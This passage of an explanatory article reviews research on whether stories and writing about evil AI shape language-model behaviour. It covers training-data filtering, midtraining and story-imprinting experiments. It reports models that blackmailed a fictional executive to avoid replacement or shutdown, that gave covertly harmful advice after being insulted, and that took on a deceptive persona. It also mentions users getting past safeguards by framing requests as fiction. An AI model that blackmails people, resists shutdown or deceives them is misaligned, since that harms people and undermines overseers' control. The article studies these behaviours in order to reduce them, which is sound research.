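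Part of the benefit of removing text may also come from the test's design. The test offers two answers, so a model that guesses makes the bad choice half the time, which is not far from 45%. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Tice and colleagues reversed the order of the answers and averaged the results, which pulls such a model's score towards 50%. For example, a model that chose by position on half the questions and made the bad choice on 31% of the rest would score about 40%. This could account for some of the gap between 31% and 45%, but not for the much larger effect of good examples.

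Fiction was only part of the material used in the experiment. The text that Tice and colleagues removed included factual discussion of AI, and the documents they added included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. Stories alone gave disappointing results. One collection of out-of-copyright fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, improved behaviour much less than documents about how AIs act in high-stakes situations.

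This may conflict less with Anthropic's results than it seems. Anthropic wrote its stories around the behaviour it wanted, whereas Huckleberry Finn's companion faced few of the decisions in the test. Tice and colleagues also point out that many of the words in a story are about scenery, plot and other characters. Their models were far smaller than Claude and may have been worse at drawing a general lesson from a story. They had the resources to train each version only once, so chance differences between runs may also have affected the results.

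### Learning different lessons from the same training

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents used earlier in training can change what a model learns from later training. They trained two copies of a model on documents explaining a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One set attributed the preference to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical training on cheese preferences. The first came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

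This extra stage between pretraining and post-training also reduced agentic misalignment. Li and colleagues wrote documents explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Training on these documents and on examples of good behaviour cut one model's rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%, and another's from 54% to 7%. Neither the documents nor the examples achieved this alone, though one of the models did about as well without the documents when it had enough examples that included written reasoning.

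The documents mostly explained principles, so the experiment provides no specific evidence about fiction. But it makes the self-fulfilling hypothesis more plausible, because it shows that two models can learn different things from the same post-training if they were trained on different text beforehand. A model trained on a lot of text about treacherous machines might treat examples of obedience as the behaviour of an AI that is biding its time.

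### Villains who are not machines

A model may learn bad behaviour from human characters too. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers at Truthful AI trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then did the same in 16% of test conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

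The model learned most from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters and dismissive ones each had a different odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows. The model picked up the helpful characters' habit in about half of the test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. If pretraining works the same way, a polite assistant would be less likely to imitate SHODAN, which is openly contemptuous, than a courteous adviser who quietly betrays people. HAL, or GLaDOS in its more encouraging moments, would therefore be the greater concern.

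In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the model significantly more than stories about humans. Removing every fictional AI from the training data would therefore leave in many characters who might influence a model just as much. But the researchers trained the model directly on small sets of artificial stories, and in some of their experiments the effect was much weaker when they mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

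### Other explanations for the blackmail

Some people think AI systems would resist being shut down even if nobody had ever written about AIs doing so. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* argues that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal after someone switches it off. A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article made the same argument. In his view, fictional and real AIs both behave badly because it makes sense given their goals.

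The models' reasoning gives some support to the idea that they resist shutdown to protect their goals. In an example published by Kutasov and colleagues, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it could no longer do so if it were shut down. But Hryszko notes that models also used blackmail when their replacement would have pursued the same goal, which is hard to explain if they were acting only to protect the goal.

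The two explanations can also both be right, because the training data includes the argument for self-preservation. One of the passages that most influenced the early assistant's power-seeking replies described a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee. A model might resist shutdown because it inferred that doing so serves its goal, or because its training data often describes AIs resisting shutdown. Its written reasoning could look the same in both cases.

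Hryszko blames post-training. Developers reward models for pleasing users, but also for being suspicious of them, since a harmless-looking request may be an attack. He compares this to the contradictory orders that, according to Arthur C. Clarke's sequel *2010*, drove HAL to murder in *2001*. To test the idea, he changed only how the instructions described the model's relationship with the people it worked with. Threats and other coercive replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.5% to 19%.

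Only one of the four models Hryszko tested behaved coercively often enough for a clear comparison. He also changed the models' instructions, not their training, so the result can't show that contradictory training caused the problem. A friendlier description of the relationship might equally have made the scenario resemble the opening of a different kind of story.

Safety research is another possible source of bad examples. According to Transformer, Anthropic found during Claude 4's training that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, and Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove this behaviour. The source was probably a set of research transcripts rather than a novel or film. This is one of the clearest cases of writing about AI misbehaviour leading a commercial model to misbehave.

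### What the headlines left out

The full headline of Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) blames "the science fiction the model read on the way up". According to the article, Anthropic had found that too much science fiction was the most plausible explanation. Kutasov and colleagues, however, mainly blamed missing safety training, and used "most likely" only when describing where the model's expectations of AIs came from. The model also threatened an invented executive, not its testers.

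Anthropic seems to have contributed to the confusion. Space Daily reports that the company told journalists the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. That claim is more definite than the research paper's, but also broader, since internet text includes much besides fiction.

*Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) connects the research to a different problem, that of users getting around a model's safeguards by claiming to be writing a story. In the blackmail tests, by contrast, researchers presented the situation as real, and the explanation is that the model treated it as a story anyway.

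A model can learn to imitate a human fear without sharing it, so stories about evil AI may still be harmful as training data even if they "say more about us than they do about language models", a sceptical view introduced in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026).

### Should writers change what they write?

A single author can do very little about this. A novel of 80,000 words is about 107,000 tokens, roughly one five-millionth of the 500 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining. A famous story has more influence because people quote and discuss it, but even its author cannot withdraw the existing copies or what others have written about it.

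Companies have better options because they choose the training data. They could remove stories about evil AI, or label them as bad examples so the model learns to treat them differently. The option with the best evidence so far is adding examples of AI behaving well. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding these late in training, so a company could improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Models trained with the added examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average in general ability tests, a drop the researchers hope to reduce.

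Removing dark stories could also backfire. A model that knows nothing about deception may be worse at recognising it, and the good examples that worked best often included the temptation to do wrong. For people, a warning such as *System Shock* may be useful because it shows what can happen when someone removes a safeguard. It would be odd to give up such warnings to fix a training problem that developers can apparently reduce with a few million tokens of good advice.

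Writers who want to help could still portray traits that Marks and colleagues would like an AI to have but that seldom appear in fiction. These include being comfortable with being switched off, working well with many copies of itself, and not minding the lack of a lasting memory. Wintermute, SHODAN and GLaDOS would be poor models for any of these traits.
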